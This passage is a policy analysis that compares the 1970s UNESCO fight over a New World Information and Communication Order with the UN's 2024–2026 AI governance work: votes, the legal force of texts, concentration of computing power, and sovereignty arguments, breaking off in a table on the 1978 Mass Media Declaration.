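# What the Fight over a New World Information Order Predicts for UN AI Governance

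## The information order dispute at UNESCO and the UN's work on AI

The New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO) was a programme for a fairer distribution of news, media and communication technology between countries. Developing countries pressed for it from 1976, mainly at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. They objected that information flowed mostly from rich countries to poor ones and that Western media reported on them inaccurately. The United States responded by defending the free flow of information, the principle that news and media should cross borders without state restriction. The argument lasted more than a decade. Cold War blocs fought over the wording of UNESCO texts, and the United States and then the United Kingdom left UNESCO.

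Since 2024 the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, has passed resolutions on artificial intelligence, appointed a scientific panel and started a yearly dialogue between governments. This work may lead to safety commitments, in which states agree to limit, test, monitor or report on AI systems to prevent serious harm. The UNESCO dispute is relevant to whether such commitments can hold when a major power rejects them as barriers to development. In that dispute, a UN body also tried to set terms for a technology over the objections of the country that led in it, and the outcome is known.

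### Votes, money and staff at UNESCO

The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), adopted in 1945 and amended many times since, gives each member state one vote in the General Conference, regardless of its size or financial contribution. The Conference meets every two years to decide policy and settles most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. Decolonisation had given developing countries that majority by the time the dispute began. The 75 developing countries that met in Algiers in 1973 already made up more than half of the UN's membership, as Nordenstreng (2011) noted in *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO*.

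An Executive Board of 58 states supervises UNESCO's work between sessions of the General Conference. A Director-General runs the secretariat, the permanent staff. The Board nominates the Director-General and the Conference appoints them, under today's rules for four years, renewable once. The Director-General has no vote but drafts the programme and budget and can put proposals to both bodies, so the office has more influence than its formal powers suggest. Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, Director-General during the dispute, set up the MacBride Commission, a group of experts on the world's communication problems, when the 1976 session nearly broke down.

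Most of the regular budget comes from assessed dues, compulsory payments that each member owes according to a formula. UNESCO takes its scale from the UN's, which rests mainly on national income. The Conference approves both the budget and how members share it, so states that pay very little can outvote those that pay most of it. When the United States stopped its payments in 2011, it was providing 22 per cent of the budget, according to UN News (2023), but it had one vote, like every other member. A member that owes more than its dues for the current and previous year loses its vote unless the Conference excuses it. The Director-General may also accept voluntary funds from governments, institutions and private donors, who, unlike members paying dues, have no obligation to give.

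A state can easily leave UNESCO by sending the Director-General a notice, which takes effect on 31 December of the following year. The state still owes whatever it owed on that date. In 1995 the Conference voted to replace the 31 December rule with a fixed period of twenty-four months, but too few members have accepted the change for it to enter into force. A state can rejoin by depositing a new instrument of acceptance.

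### The legal force of the texts

UNESCO and the General Assembly produce several kinds of text, and a state's obligations differ a good deal from one to the next.

| Text | Majority needed | What a state owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO declaration | Simple | No duty under the constitution |
| UNESCO recommendation | Simple | Submit it to the national authorities within a year, and report on action taken |
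| UNESCO convention | Two thirds | The same, and full legal compliance if the state ratifies |
| General Assembly resolution | Simple, or two thirds on important questions | No legal duty on subjects such as AI |

UNESCO's constitution has no separate category for declarations, which are statements of principle that the Conference adopts under its ordinary voting rule. The Mass Media Declaration of 1978, the most bitterly contested text of the dispute, was one. Governments must submit a recommendation, such as UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, to whichever national body could act on it, usually the legislature, but that body is free to do nothing. Only a convention creates law, and only for the states that ratify it, so a government may vote for a convention and never be bound by it.

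On matters like AI, the UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss and recommend, but its resolutions do not bind states. Its decisions do take direct effect within the UN, for example on the budget or the membership of UN bodies. In February 2026 the Assembly could therefore appoint the members of its AI panel even though the United States voted against, since no state has a veto there, but it could not have ordered the United States to give them any information.

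Governments still fight over non-binding texts because later texts cite them and national laws borrow from them. A state that has joined a consensus adoption (passing a text without a vote because no state objects strongly enough to ask for one) also finds it harder to disown the wording afterwards.

### Two chronologies

The first chronology follows Nordenstreng's dates up to 1981. Nordenstreng, a Finnish professor and president of a journalists' organisation based in Prague, was one of three people who negotiated the Mass Media Declaration behind the scenes. He sympathised with the new order, and his names for the stages ("decolonization offensive", "corporate offensive") reflect this, but the dates are not in dispute. The dates of the departures and returns come mainly from The Straits Times (2017) and UN News.

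- 1970: Developing countries begin what Nordenstreng counts as a six-year offensive against "information imperialism".
- 1972: UNESCO adopts a declaration on satellite broadcasting that points to the receiving country's prior consent as a condition.
- 1973: The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing states outside the US and Soviet alliances, calls in Algiers for joint action on mass communication.
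- May 1974: The General Assembly declares a New International Economic Order, the model for the later demand about information.
- March to August 1976: Non-Aligned meetings in Tunis, New Delhi and Colombo set out the demand for a new information order.
- October to November 1976: UNESCO's General Conference in Nairobi postpones the draft Mass Media Declaration.
- Late 1978: The General Conference in Paris adopts the declaration by consensus.
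- Autumn 1980: The General Conference in Belgrade receives the MacBride Commission's report and agrees by consensus on what the new order could include.
- 1981: Western media organisations rally against the new order at a conference in Talloires, France.
- December 1984: The United States leaves, having called UNESCO politicised, badly managed and hostile to a free press, as ThePrint recounts.
- 1985: The United Kingdom and Singapore leave.
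- 1997: The United Kingdom returns.
- 2003: The United States returns.
- 2007: Singapore returns.
- 2011: The United States stops paying after UNESCO admits Palestine as a member.
- October 2017: The United States announces its second withdrawal.
- 2023: The United States returns again.
- July 2025: The United States announces its third withdrawal, which takes effect on 31 December 2026.

The second chronology covers less than three years. It begins with agreement on a resolution that the United States drafted, and by its end the Assembly's members are taking recorded votes.

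- 21 March 2024: The Assembly adopts the American text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. Morning Star counted 123 co-sponsors, China among them.
- 1 July 2024: The Assembly adopts a second resolution, led by China, on helping developing countries build AI capacity.
- September 2024: World leaders adopt the Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital cooperation in which they promise a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI.
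- 26 August 2025: The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 by consensus, setting the terms for both bodies.
- 12 February 2026: The Assembly appoints the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay vote against.
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) meets in Geneva with delegations from 163 countries, and the Panel presents a preliminary report.
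- 16 October 2026: The Assembly's president names Saint Kitts and Nevis's and South Korea's ambassadors as co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027.
- 24 November 2026: The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approves a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57.
- December 2026: The Russian draft is due before the full Assembly.

EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions in the November vote, while the Russian daily Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. By either count, fewer than half of the states taking part voted in favour.

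### When a commitment holds

In the rest of this report, a safety commitment holds if it sets a specific duty, the states that build the most capable AI systems act on it, and it survives a major power's objection.

The first test is whether the wording is specific. A duty is specific when an outsider could tell whether a state had broken it, so the text must state who has to do what, and by when. A promise to promote trustworthy AI fails because almost any conduct is compatible with it. The second test is whether the duty changes the behaviour of a few countries. Ratification by a hundred states with no advanced AI industry would do little for safety if the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest systems, changed nothing. The third test is whether the duty lasts. Most commitments look sound on the day they are adopted, but they are really tested when a powerful government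 decides that the duty is too burdensome and says so.

Suppose that in 2028 the General Assembly adopted a resolution under which every state would require its AI developers to test whether any model above a stated size could help with biological weapons, and would send the results to a UN office within thirty days of the model's release. This commitment would easily pass the first test, because anyone with the release dates and the office's register could list the states in default. It would fail the second if neither Washington nor Beijing passed a law to carry it out and the register filled with notices from countries where nobody trains such models. It would fail the third if, a year later, one of those two governments said the thirty-day rule was holding back its industry and asked for a recorded vote, and the other states tried to win back consensus by replacing the duty with an invitation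 to share information "as appropriate".

The second and third tests overlap more in AI than in most fields, because the major powers most likely to object are also the states whose conduct counts. If one of them objects and stops complying, the commitment can survive only if the others keep to it and the objector comes back, or if the objector's companies keep complying for their own reasons, such as access to foreign markets.

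A specialist in international law might call this bar too high. Non-binding texts often work slowly, as officials get used to them and legislatures copy them, and UNESCO's duty to put recommendations before national authorities rests on that expectation. The objection is fair for culture or education. It is weaker for a commitment meant to prevent a serious accident or misuse, because a rule that starts to have an effect ten years late may come too late to prevent the harm.

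None of the UN's new AI bodies can impose such a duty. Under resolution 79/325, the Panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue discusses policy, according to the UN's account of the adoption, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025). The Geneva meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, its recurring themes included AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, and the protection of human rights and children. Any specific safety duty would need a further text, which states have yet to negotiate.

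### Who asks for rules, and who invokes development

The two cases are hard to compare mainly because the parties have partly changed places. At UNESCO the developing countries asked for rules in the name of development, and the United States resisted in the name of liberty. On AI, the United States now uses the development-barrier argument, the claim that a rule should be rejected because it slows economic growth, innovation or access to technology. Before the vote on the Panel, the American delegate called both new bodies an overreach and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. This was a change from 2024, when the United States voted for a resolution on military AI. It voted against a similar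 one in 2025, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported.

The developing countries, however, have not switched sides. In the same debate on the Panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, their negotiating bloc at the UN, and asked for "comprehensive international frameworks". The bloc mainly wants such frameworks to give it a share in the technology and a say in how it is governed. China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". A government can want all of that and still resist limits on the systems it hopes to build or buy.

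The United States and the Group of 77 have also come to mean different things by "development". In the American objection it is the pace at which an industry advances, while for the Group of 77 it is public services, education and health, the subjects of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Washington openly rejects the second meaning. The State Department's spokesperson Tammy Bruce (2025), in *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural*, listed UNESCO's attention to those goals among the reasons for leaving the agency again, and called the goals "a globalist, ideological agenda for international development".

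The November vote divided states partly as the disputes of the 1970s had. Moscow introduced the draft, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and the Western states opposed it. But the draft was about the UN's role in non-military uses of AI for development, and contained little that would count as a safety commitment. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Paraguay voted against, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. In 2025, Russia and the United States had both voted against the resolution on military AI. Predictions based on each state's position in the 1970s would have been wrong about several of these votes. The earlier dispute is a safer guide to how majorities form, what vague wording achieves and what a withdrawal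 leads to.

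## How unequal control of information became a demand at the UN

The states that demanded a new information order in the 1970s had better evidence than their predecessors, but the UN had been hearing the same complaint for twenty years. In 1952 the General Assembly called for a concrete plan to help "under-developed countries" build independent news organisations. In 1962 it noted that 70 per cent of the world's population lacked adequate information facilities, and it invited rich countries to help. UNESCO did not set up a major programme for this until 1980. Nordenstreng argued that supporters could not force the issue until decolonisation and the growth of the socialist bloc gave them enough votes. By his account, little in the new order was new except the number of states behind it.

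### The evidence on news and television

Newspapers that could not afford foreign correspondents bought foreign news from agencies, which sold the same stories to clients worldwide. Four Western agencies led this trade in the 1970s: Associated Press and United Press International in the United States, Reuters in Britain and Agence France-Presse in France. An editor in Dar es Salaam who wanted news from Lagos usually got it through London or Paris.

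Mustapha Masmoudi, a Tunisian official who sat on the MacBride Commission, estimated that the big agencies supplied almost 80 per cent of world news and gave only 20 to 30 per cent of their coverage to developing countries, where almost three quarters of humanity lived. These were the estimates of a leading advocate of the new order, and the agencies' share of world news also depends on whether one counts the stories they sent or the stories newspapers printed. Western governments objected to the proposed remedy, but they did not seriously dispute that a few agencies dominated international news.

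The data on television were firmer. In 1973 UNESCO asked two Finnish researchers at the University of Tampere, Tapio Varis and Nordenstreng, for a study, as Varis's interviewer recalled in Chasqui's *Flujo internacional de programas de televisión*. UNESCO published the result as *Television Traffic: A One-Way Street?* (1974). For the first part, the researchers inventoried what television stations in many countries showed and how much of it came from abroad. They also surveyed the international networks through which companies sold and exchanged programmes. The second part reported on a symposium in Tampere where participants discussed the findings.

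American stations imported only 1 or 2 per cent of what they showed, while Guatemala's imported more than four fifths. But New Zealand, a rich country, imported about three quarters. The study's figures on American exports, which Cinema Canada reprinted some years later, also don't show a simple divide between rich and poor countries. African and Middle Eastern countries took between 10 and 20 per cent of various companies' exports. Measured in dollars, the largest markets were Canada, with 19 per cent of foreign income, Australia with 18, Japan with 17 and the United Kingdom with 12, which together paid two thirds of the total. A boycott by developing countries would have cost American companies little, which may be one reason their governments took the matter to the UN, where they held a majority.

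An inventory of this kind shows where programmes come from but not how they affect viewers, so the claim that imports amounted to domination needed a further argument. Urho Kekkonen, the president of Finland, a capitalist country, was one of the people who supplied it. He told the Tampere symposium that there was an international "communication imperialism", comparable to what he saw as the bourgeois dominance of the Finnish press.

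### From Algiers to Colombo

The Non-Aligned Movement adopted the same argument at its 1973 summit in Algiers. Its members declared that imperialism operated in cultural and social life as well as in politics and economics, and they called for joint action on mass communication. Within months, oil-exporting countries had driven up the price of oil, which seemed to give developing countries economic leverage in addition to their majority in the General Assembly. In May 1974 they used that majority to pass the declaration on a New International Economic Order, which asserted each state's full sovereignty over its natural resources and called for fairer terms of trade.

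Supporters of the economic declaration had described an unequal economic structure, traced it to colonial rule and asked the UN to set out principles for a fairer one. Non-Aligned governments applied the same reasoning to information at three meetings in 1976.

A symposium in Tunis in March was the first of their meetings to describe the media in terms of an international order. Nordenstreng, in *The New World Information and Communication Order*, quotes its resolution that, because information was out of balance, the developing countries themselves had to change the situation and achieve "the decolonisation of information". Nobody in Tunis was yet asking the United States for anything.

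Information ministers meeting in New Delhi in July founded the Press Agencies Pool of the Non-Aligned Countries. Yugoslavia's agency, Tanjug, had begun a similar exchange the year before. National agencies chose which stories to send in, and the other members could reprint them. The pool was cheap and needed no permission from the West. But governments ran most of the agencies, so much of the pool's content was official news, and editors with a choice had little reason to prefer it to Reuters.

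The heads of state who met in Colombo in August endorsed the ministers' work and resolved that a new order in information was "as vital as a new international economic order". The movement now had 87 members, up from 75 in Algiers. Two months later these countries arrived at UNESCO's General Conference with a common position.

Linking the demand to the economic order brought it the support of an existing coalition. The link also made it harder for Western governments to agree, because conceding the principle on news might seem to concede it on raw materials and multinational companies. Nordenstreng, who favoured the link, acknowledges that it turned the new information order into a highly political issue.

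A "right to communicate" was another candidate for the leading idea. Jean d'Arcy, a French media expert, had proposed it, and Sweden brought it into UNESCO's programme in 1974. It was based on human rights, and few other Western governments showed interest. Developing countries came to like it as a collective right that protected their cultures, but they backed the new order, which was more clearly their own. That choice mattered later because a right to communicate would have given citizens a claim against their own governments as well as against foreign companies, while a new order between states did not have to address citizens' claims against their governments.

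The movement was also less united than its resolutions suggested. Some members, including Uganda and Tanzania, were at war with one another, and their governments ranged from elected ones to military dictatorships. They could agree more easily on a broad demand for a fairer order than on any detailed rule about the press.

### The New Delhi Declaration and the Western answer

The ministers in New Delhi also issued a declaration, and its first six points contain most of the case for the new order:

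1. Global information flows were inadequate and unbalanced. A few countries held the means of communication, and most of the others were passive recipients.
2. The situation prolonged colonial dependence, because it left a few people to decide what the world should know and how.
3. A few agencies in a few developed countries distributed the news, so other peoples had to see each other, and even themselves, through those agencies.
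4. Dependence in information was a legacy of colonialism, like political and economic dependence, and it slowed political and economic growth.
5. Where a few monopolise the means of information, freedom of information "really comes to mean freedom of these few" to spread what they choose. Everyone else in practice loses the right to inform and to be informed objectively and accurately.
6. The Non-Aligned countries were particular victims. International media played down or misrepresented their efforts for peace and a fairer economy, and denigrated their attempts to protect their independence.

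Agency and television data could support the first and third points. The fourth concerned development. The ministers held that growth suffered because the market had no rules, whereas the United States now argues that rules on AI are a barrier to development.

The fifth point was the most original. The ministers argued that a freedom is worth little to someone who cannot pay to use it, whereas defenders of the free flow of information treated freedom as the absence of interference. By that standard, a Tanzanian agency was as free as Reuters to report from any capital in the world. Nordenstreng saw three breaks here with the traditional liberal theory of the press. The declaration implied that an unregulated market ends in monopoly and that a right to information needs material means. It also set a standard for content by requiring news to be objective and accurate.

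Western critics answered that state control of news is worse than imbalance. American publishers founded the World Press Freedom Committee, a lobby that described the new order as a set of "authoritarian proposals", and the British journalist Rosemary Righter made the case more fully in *Whose News?* (1978). Their argument was roughly that a standard of accuracy has no effect unless somebody decides which reports meet it, and under an agreement between governments, a government would decide. Many of the governments asking for the new order already controlled the press at home, and the agreement would give them an international text to justify it. A state monopoly also prevents editors from looking for another source, as they can when they dislike what Reuters sends.

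This answer is strong against the sixth point, in which ministers complained about coverage of their own policies. It was also well founded in practice, because a Soviet-backed draft then before UNESCO suggested that states were responsible for the conduct of media under their jurisdiction. It is much weaker against the first three points. More reporters, cheaper cables and stronger local agencies would have reduced the imbalance without giving officials any say over content, and the Western argument contained no reason to refuse them. The declaration therefore combined two separable demands, one for the means to produce information and one for influence over what others produced. Its drafters had little reason to separate them, and its opponents found the second easier to attack.

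### Unequal control of AI

The complaint about AI also starts from figures. Most of them come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The table's last row comes from *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI, which uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022.

| Measure | United States | China | Rest of the world |
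|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI computing power installed since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

The numbers vary with the method. The United Nations University (UNU) counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, but its ratio of American to Chinese models is almost the same as the Panel's. The Chinese share is the least certain, because smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in about a third of China's total computing power by the end of 2025. The United States has more than half on every measure, and China has more than all the remaining countries combined on the first two.

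Companies hold most of this capacity. Private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The Panel also found steps further up the supply chain where a single firm has 80 per cent or more of the world market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those used for AI.

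The Panel also reported that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. Participation has since widened, with 163 countries sending delegations to the Dialogue in Geneva, but attending a two-day meeting gives a government no power over AI developers.

The Panel comes closest to the New Delhi Declaration in how it defines the problem. Its members distinguish access to AI from the capacity to shape it. A country can rent a foreign model over the internet and use it well in clinics and schools without controlling its standards, its safeguards or how well it fits local needs. The ministers of 1976 had distinguished receiving news from producing it in much the same way. At the Geneva session on safe AI, the Costa Rican co-chair came close to their second point.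 According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, she told delegates that "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." She meant that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have the most influence over which risks researchers measure, which tests count and in which languages. She added that Africa had attracted 3 per cent of the world's data-centre investment in 2024.

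The Panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit the way people use the technology locally. Its example is an East African fraud carried out in local languages through mobile-money services, which a filter built around English-language bank scams could easily miss.

### What governments put first

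Before the first Dialogue, the UN asked governments, organisations and individuals for their priorities and received 1,532 written submissions by the deadline of 30 April 2026, according to its page on the meeting. The page does not rank the answers, but the trade site IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, and more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. People Matters, a business publication, gives the same ranking and presents it as the UN's.

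The ranking should be read with caution because respondents chose to take part and the published reports do not break governments down by income or region. It does not show that governments care little about safety. A ministry can consider a risk serious and still put first what it cannot get without outside help, whereas companies and campaign groups do not expect the UN to build them a data centre.

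The gap between governments and everyone else still matters for any future safety commitment, because only governments vote. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres put safety first and capacity third among his four priorities when he opened the Dialogue. He asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify risks. The governments he was addressing had asked first for capacity. The resolution that created the Dialogue lets them pursue this, since its themes include building high-performance computing capacity in developing countries.

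### Sovereignty over content and over computing power

In the 1970s information sovereignty, a state's claim to control the information that entered, left or described its country, tied these demands together. The satellite declaration of 1972 is a clear example. If a foreign satellite needed a country's consent to broadcast to its people, the government could refuse. A state needed almost no resources to make such a claim, which worked by blocking information from abroad.

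Governments that want sovereignty in AI mostly want to bring technology into their countries. The Panel's report describes a growing belief that a country needs computing power within its own borders for its autonomy, leverage and security. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that more governments are pursuing "sovereign AI" strategies while the largest computing facilities remain in a few countries. Many governments also want to keep sensitive data at home and to have models that a foreign supplier cannot switch off.

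Open-weight models meet the last two wishes cheaply. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model locally and adapt it. No company can then withdraw the model, see how people use it or stop them from misusing it, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further. A safety commitment that restricted the release of powerful open-weight models would therefore close the cheapest route to independence for poorer countries. Those countries would have some reason to call it a barrier to development, making the American argument for a different purpose.

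The United States has answered the demand by offering its own version of sovereignty. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, nearly fifty years after the Non-Aligned ministers met in the same city, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, promoted "real AI sovereignty". New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* reported that he defined it as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic and invited countries to buy American systems through an export programme that could also include their own leading companies. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes this as an adjustment to what the audience wanted, since Kratsios did not present the full American package as suitable for every country.

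In the same speech Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, because governance had to be local and serve particular peoples. He used sovereignty to argue against having any UN texts, whereas developing countries in the 1970s had used it to argue for them.

His definition leaves out reliance on suppliers. A government can own a building full of American chips and still depend on American companies for replacements, updates and newer models, and on Washington for export licences. US export controls already limit how far the Chinese chipmaker Huawei can improve its products. The Panel wrote that better global access to computing power, together with regional development and investment in more languages, would make lagging countries less dependent and mitigate "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support".

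A second American version appears in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay in the State Department's Substack newsletter. The essay calls a nation sovereign when it can invent what does not yet exist, an ability it names "innovation sovereignty". Copying old breakthroughs does not count, since "half the world can do that". The essay gives the example of 5G mobile networks, for which the United States had no national manufacturer of the core radio equipment and did not spend a fortune creating one.

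The advice against copying everything is sensible, and few governments could afford to try. But as a definition of sovereignty, it suits the United States, which wrote it. Institutions outside the United States and China produced 13 of the 107 notable models of 2025, so by this standard most of the world is not sovereign in AI and is unlikely to become so. A country that followed Kratsios's advice and bought the best foreign technology would not be sovereign by the State Department's test.

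### Where the parallel breaks

In the 1970s, governments complained about receiving large amounts of information that others controlled, whereas the main complaint about AI is that too little of it reaches them. The Panel's concern that systems trained mostly on dominant languages will push other cultures aside is similar to part of the older complaint, but a government that fears being left without AI has less reason to ask for limits on what foreigners may send than governments did in the 1970s.

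Poorer countries also find it much harder to build their own alternative now. The Non-Aligned countries could start a news pool with agencies they already had, but the Panel's members think that coalitions of countries may have to combine their data, money, computing power, energy and talent to develop AI at all. Even China has trouble keeping up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Poorer governments therefore need the consent of the countries and companies they are complaining about, which gives those suppliers bargaining power the news agencies never had.

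No country in the older dispute held a position like China's today. China negotiates alongside the developing countries and led the 2024 resolution on capacity-building, but it is also one of the two countries where AI development is concentrated. In 1976 the movement could direct its whole complaint at Western news agencies. If the developing countries and China now demanded limits on the strongest AI systems, those limits would also restrict China, while a demand for access would bring China customers.

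The last difference is that AI could help someone attack a power grid, whereas biased foreign news could mislead or insult people but could not do that kind of harm. The Panel expects the Global South to suffer disproportionately from the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to prevent or absorb it. Governments that put capacity first therefore have a strong interest in safety as well. To pursue both together, Costa Rica's co-chair proposed that countries agree before the 2027 Dialogue on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in many languages. Enforcing a safety commitment requires this kind of capacity, since a government that cannot test a model in its own languages has to rely on the developer's account of how the model behaves.

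## How power blocs shaped the texts and the votes

When the Non-Aligned ministers met in New Delhi in July 1976, UNESCO was already considering the Mass Media Declaration, the text governments would fight over. The Soviet Union had started work on it several years earlier, for reasons that had little to do with how Western news agencies covered Africa. Developing countries then provided most of the votes that kept it alive.

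### The Soviet project, 1970 to 1975

The Soviet Union criticized the Western press before the campaign for a new information order began. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1948, Soviet delegates argued that true freedom of information was impossible while a small group of capitalists controlled the Western media, according to a chronology in *UNESCO and Freedom of Information* (1979), the record of a US House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing. In 1970 UNESCO's General Conference adopted a resolution on how the media could promote peace and counter propaganda for war, racialism and apartheid. Two years later it accepted a Soviet proposal that the Director-General prepare a declaration of principles "governing the use of the mass media" for these purposes.

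Few African or Asian governments would have wanted to vote against a text on apartheid, and it was hard to see at first what harm such a declaration could do. Moscow's motives are open to interpretation. In *Electronic Colonialism*, McPhail (1981), a Canadian communication scholar who attended UNESCO's 1978 session, thought that the Soviet Union took up the developing countries' complaints partly to embarrass Western governments. McPhail added that the Soviets had no professional objection to government control of news, which their own agency, Tass, regarded as normal. A Carter-era policy paper published by the U.S. State Department attributed a more defensive motive to them. According to the paper, the Soviets treated information as a state monopoly because they knew how useful it was for controlling their own population and how dangerous uncontrolled information from abroad could be.

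Nordenstreng described the Soviet aim more sympathetically, as bringing news agencies and foreign broadcasts under international law and professional ethics. This is compatible with the American account, since such principles would have given Moscow an argument against the Western radio stations that reached listeners in Eastern Europe.

Sweden prepared a draft for the 1974 session, but the Conference could not agree on it, so government delegates met in Paris in December 1975 to write another. A Soviet proposal there changed the character of the text. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Global Media development 1940s–1970s*, the proposed article made each state responsible for what the media under its jurisdiction did abroad.

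International law normally holds a state responsible for the acts of its own officials and agencies, not those of private citizens. A responsible state has to stop the wrongful act and make amends. If the Associated Press had sent out a false story about Tanzania, the Soviet article would have let Tanzania take its complaint to Washington. The American government could have met its responsibility only by acquiring some power over the AP, which the US Constitution denies it. The article would have changed nothing for the Soviet government, which already ran Tass. A declaration would not have been legally binding, but governments could have cited it when expelling correspondents or censoring foreign reports.

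The meeting in Paris also took up the conflict over Israel. On 10 November 1975 the UN General Assembly had resolved, by 72 votes to 35 with 32 abstentions, that Zionism was a form of racism. The Center for Israel Education writes that Moscow instigated the resolution, and that about half of the African states supported it along with the Arab, Muslim and communist countries. A month later, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Arabs, Reds Say Fight Against Zionism A Must* (1975), Algeria's delegate in Paris demanded that the media declaration oblige states to fight Zionism as they would apartheid.

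Yugoslavia, speaking for the developing countries, proposed an amendment to make the declaration cite the Assembly's resolution. Italy, speaking for the nine members of the European Economic Community, asked for a day's postponement so that delegations could get instructions. According to JTA's *Yugoslavs in UNESCO Want the Group to Accept Anti-Zionist Resolution*, diplomats said privately that the nine already had orders to vote against it and wanted the time to win over African and Latin American delegates.

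The delegates failed to reach a consensus, and an Eastern and Southern majority passed a draft that contained both the reference to Zionism and the article on state responsibility, over the united opposition of the Western countries.

### Nairobi and the delay

The draft went to the General Conference in Nairobi in October 1976, the first that UNESCO had held in Africa. Its supporters probably had the simple majority they needed, but they had reasons to hesitate. The United States had been withholding its dues, almost a third of UNESCO's budget, since December 1974 in protest at the organisation's treatment of Israel, and Western delegations might have walked out if they had lost a vote on the press. Opposition also extended beyond the American alliance to neutral Switzerland, whose delegation wrote in a confidential report that it had opposed the declaration because it undermined press freedom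 (summarised in Dodis' *Bericht über die 19. Generalkonferenz der UNESCO*, 1976).

A committee eventually recommended that the Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, prepare a new draft after broad consultations and bring it to the next session in 1978. M'Bow set up the MacBride Commission at the same time, which gave advocates of the new order another place to pursue it. In Nordenstreng's account, Western diplomats had spent the session suggesting deals to the developing countries, hoping to separate them from the socialist ones, while the Western press campaigned against UNESCO. The two most disputed provisions helped the diplomats, because Moscow had proposed state responsibility and the Arab governments cared most about the reference to Zionism. A government in West Africa or Latin America that wanted better equipment for its news agency could give up either provision without much regret.

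### Paris, 1978

UNESCO's secretariat revised the draft in 1977 and consulted about a hundred prominent people, who often disagreed with one another. The version that M'Bow issued in September 1978 still had an article on state control, and he defended it when the General Conference opened in Paris the following month. Many delegations then spoke against it. John Roberts, Canada's Secretary of State, told the Conference that neither politicians nor public servants should have any say in managing or correcting the media.

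The Western countries agreed on what they opposed but not on tactics. Britain suggested postponing the decision, and the European Community supported its own text. Some European diplomats complained that the Americans were too willing to keep the outline of the original and change only the wording. By mid-November four drafts were in circulation, two of which had articles on state control.

The committee responsible for communication met on Saturday 18 November. Its Peruvian chairman proposed delaying the debate until the following Wednesday because the latest compromise had arrived overnight, the translators had not finished, and many delegates needed instructions from home. Socialist delegates wanted to begin at once. Delegates first voted by holding up their countries' nameplates, but the two tellers got different totals and some delegates had voted the wrong way. The chairman then called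 the roll, and the committee rejected an immediate debate by 55 votes to 40, with 16 abstentions.

McPhail regarded this as a test of strength that the socialist countries and their allies lost. That is slightly overstated, since a delegate could have voted for delay simply because he had not read the new text. But the Western group had only about 25 members, so even if all of them voted for delay, some thirty other states must have done the same. The majority of December 1975 no longer existed on a question where Moscow wanted that majority's support.

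On the Wednesday, M'Bow took the chair himself and presented a text without the state-control article. Poland's delegate, whose government normally voted with Moscow, called it a historic moment for UNESCO. McPhail records a show of hands of 90 to 3 in which nobody could tell which countries had voted against, but the Associated Press reported a unanimous consensus that same day. The Conference proclaimed the declaration on 28 November. A summary of the Swiss delegation's report, Dodis' *Bericht der schweizerischen Delegation über die 20. Generalkonferenz der UNESCO* (1979), describes the session as less politicised than earlier ones, with the media text dominating the negotiations.

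The changes between the draft that went to Nairobi and the text of 1978 were as follows.

| | Draft of 1975–76 | Declaration of 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Principles governing the "use" of the mass media | Principles concerning the "contribution" of the mass media |
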